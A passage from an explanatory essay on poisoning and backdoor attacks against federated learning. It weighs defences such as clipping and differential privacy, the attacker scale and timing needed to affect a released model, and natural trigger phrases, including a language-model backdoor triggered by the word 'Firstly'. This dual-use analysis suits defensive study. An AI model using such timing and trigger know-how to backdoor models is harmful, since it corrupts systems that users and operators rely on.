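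The larger limitation is that an untargeted attack has to make the model worse on inputs that nearly every honest client is training it to get right. Honest clients' training counteracts a backdoor much less. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even against state-of-the-art server defences. Their finding that federated learning is "highly robust in practice" therefore applies only to the untargeted attacks they tested.

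Clipping was also less effective on text than on digits. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), which repeated the digit experiment, clipping with a little noise reduced backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, clipping alone left the success rates of three backdoors at 60% to 70%. The clipping limit was 5 for digits and 10 for Reddit, and a stricter limit might have worked better on text.

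Differential privacy can provide stronger protection by clipping each client's update and adding enough noise to hide any one participant's influence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their backdoor still worked under differential privacy if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a single round. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. If each round's 1,000 clients were chosen at random from ten million phones, an attacker would need to control about half a million phones to expect 50 in one round. An attacker with 100,000 phones would expect ten and would practically never get 50.

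In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that clipping and differential privacy reduce model poisoning but don't stop it completely, and usually lower accuracy.

Operators may use fewer safeguards than researchers propose. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in real applications. Rules that compare every pair of updates take a lot of computation in large rounds, since a round with 5,000 clients has about 12.5 million pairs, while clipping measures each update only once.

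Limiting how much data each client can contribute is another simple safeguard, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found it highly effective against untargeted data poisoning. Without a limit, one phone with 100 times the average amount of data would have about 9% of the weight in a FedAvg round of 1,000 phones, nearly as much as the single attacker had in the Neurotoxin experiment.

### Reaching a released model

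If an operator trains a model for 3,000 rounds, as Google did for its Japanese keyboard, and releases the final version, a short attack at a random point in training has about a 0.2% chance of affecting the release if its effect lasts five rounds, as a label flip's might. The chance rises to about 2% if the effect lasts 67 rounds, as the Neurotoxin backdoor did after a 40-round attack, and to about 33% if it lasts 1,000 rounds. These lifespans come from simulations with ten clients per round, so they may be very different with thousands.

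An attacker who knew the schedule could wait for the final rounds, but this is difficult for an outsider. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a phone makes its predictions with a separate model from the one it is training. Someone who only feeds false data to the phone therefore can't tell from its predictions whether training is nearly over or the poison has taken effect. An attacker who has broken into the phone can inspect the model being trained, but only when the server selects that phone.

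NIST's taxonomy also notes that most backdoors in federated models are forgotten if malicious clients don't participate regularly. On a phone network, different phones can maintain the backdoor. An attacker with 10,000 of the ten million phones would have about one in each round until the release, even if no phone took part twice. But this would be a sustained attack, and the limits on its strength described earlier would still apply.

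A malicious hospital doesn't need a lasting effect because it can take part in the last round of training. Even label flipping could then affect the released model, as the last-round comparison by Tolpegin and colleagues suggests, unless the operator tests each class before release.

### Who supplies the trigger

If label flipping has made a released spam filter misclassify a whole type of spam, the filter will fail whenever that type arrives, with no trigger needed. A backdoor does harm only when its trigger appears in the input, and if the trigger is artificial, someone has to add it.

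Triggering a backdoor is easy when the attacker also provides the inputs. A spammer can add a phrase to an email, and a person can wear particular glasses in front of a camera. Triggering one on a phone keyboard is much harder because the victim does the typing.

A participant can also supply the trigger in vertical federated learning, where organisations hold different information about the same people. Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an insurer that combines its data with data from a health centre and a wearable device company. All three take part in each prediction as well as in training. The wearable device company could install a backdoor and later send the trigger itself, so that the model approves an application it should reject. The insurer can't simply exclude the company, because the model depends on its data.

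However, the company may not know what the model predicts, how many classes it has or which customers belong to each class. Zhao and colleagues conclude that none of the attacks in the study would be feasible without some knowledge of this kind.

A backdoor with a natural trigger can activate without the attacker present, because ordinary users enter the trigger themselves. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* gives the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after "my favorite restaurant is". Honest users' updates help correct the model's response to a common phrase like this. A rarer phrase would get less correction but would also affect fewer people.

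A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase can still be useful to an attacker if the system has many users. Suppose ten million people each type 50 sentences a day, and one sentence in ten million contains the phrase. The backdoor would be triggered about 50 times a day. If each training round uses 1,000 phones with 500 sentences each, only about one round in 20 would include an honest example of the phrase. That example would be on a single phone, whose update makes up only a thousandth of the average, so training on honest data may do little to weaken the backdoor.

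In Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiments with honest clients, inserting the everyday word "Firstly" into questions triggered the backdoor about as well as inserting meaningless strings of letters. But trivia questions rarely contain "Firstly", so the clean data probably included few examples that contradicted the backdoor. A dataset of ordinary conversations would include many more, so this result doesn't show that common words are equally good triggers in general.

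### Documented attacks

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning incidents, none of them in federated learning:

- In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through.
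- People submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, which caused it to misclassify that family.

All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and the attackers needed only to supply the data. Federated systems that continue training have the same weakness, although averaging over many clients gives each attacker less influence.

According to its abstract, the book chapter *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, includes examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. The abstract lists the sources as documented incidents, academic research or industry reports and names no attacked system, so the examples could include simulations as well as real attacks.

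The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A backdoor is much harder to notice than Tay's obvious, public failure, especially when the operator cannot inspect the training data. Even a general loss of accuracy may go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. An operator who does discover an attack may also prefer not to disclose it.

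Suppose each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public. After ten such attacks, there would still be a 60% chance that none had become public.
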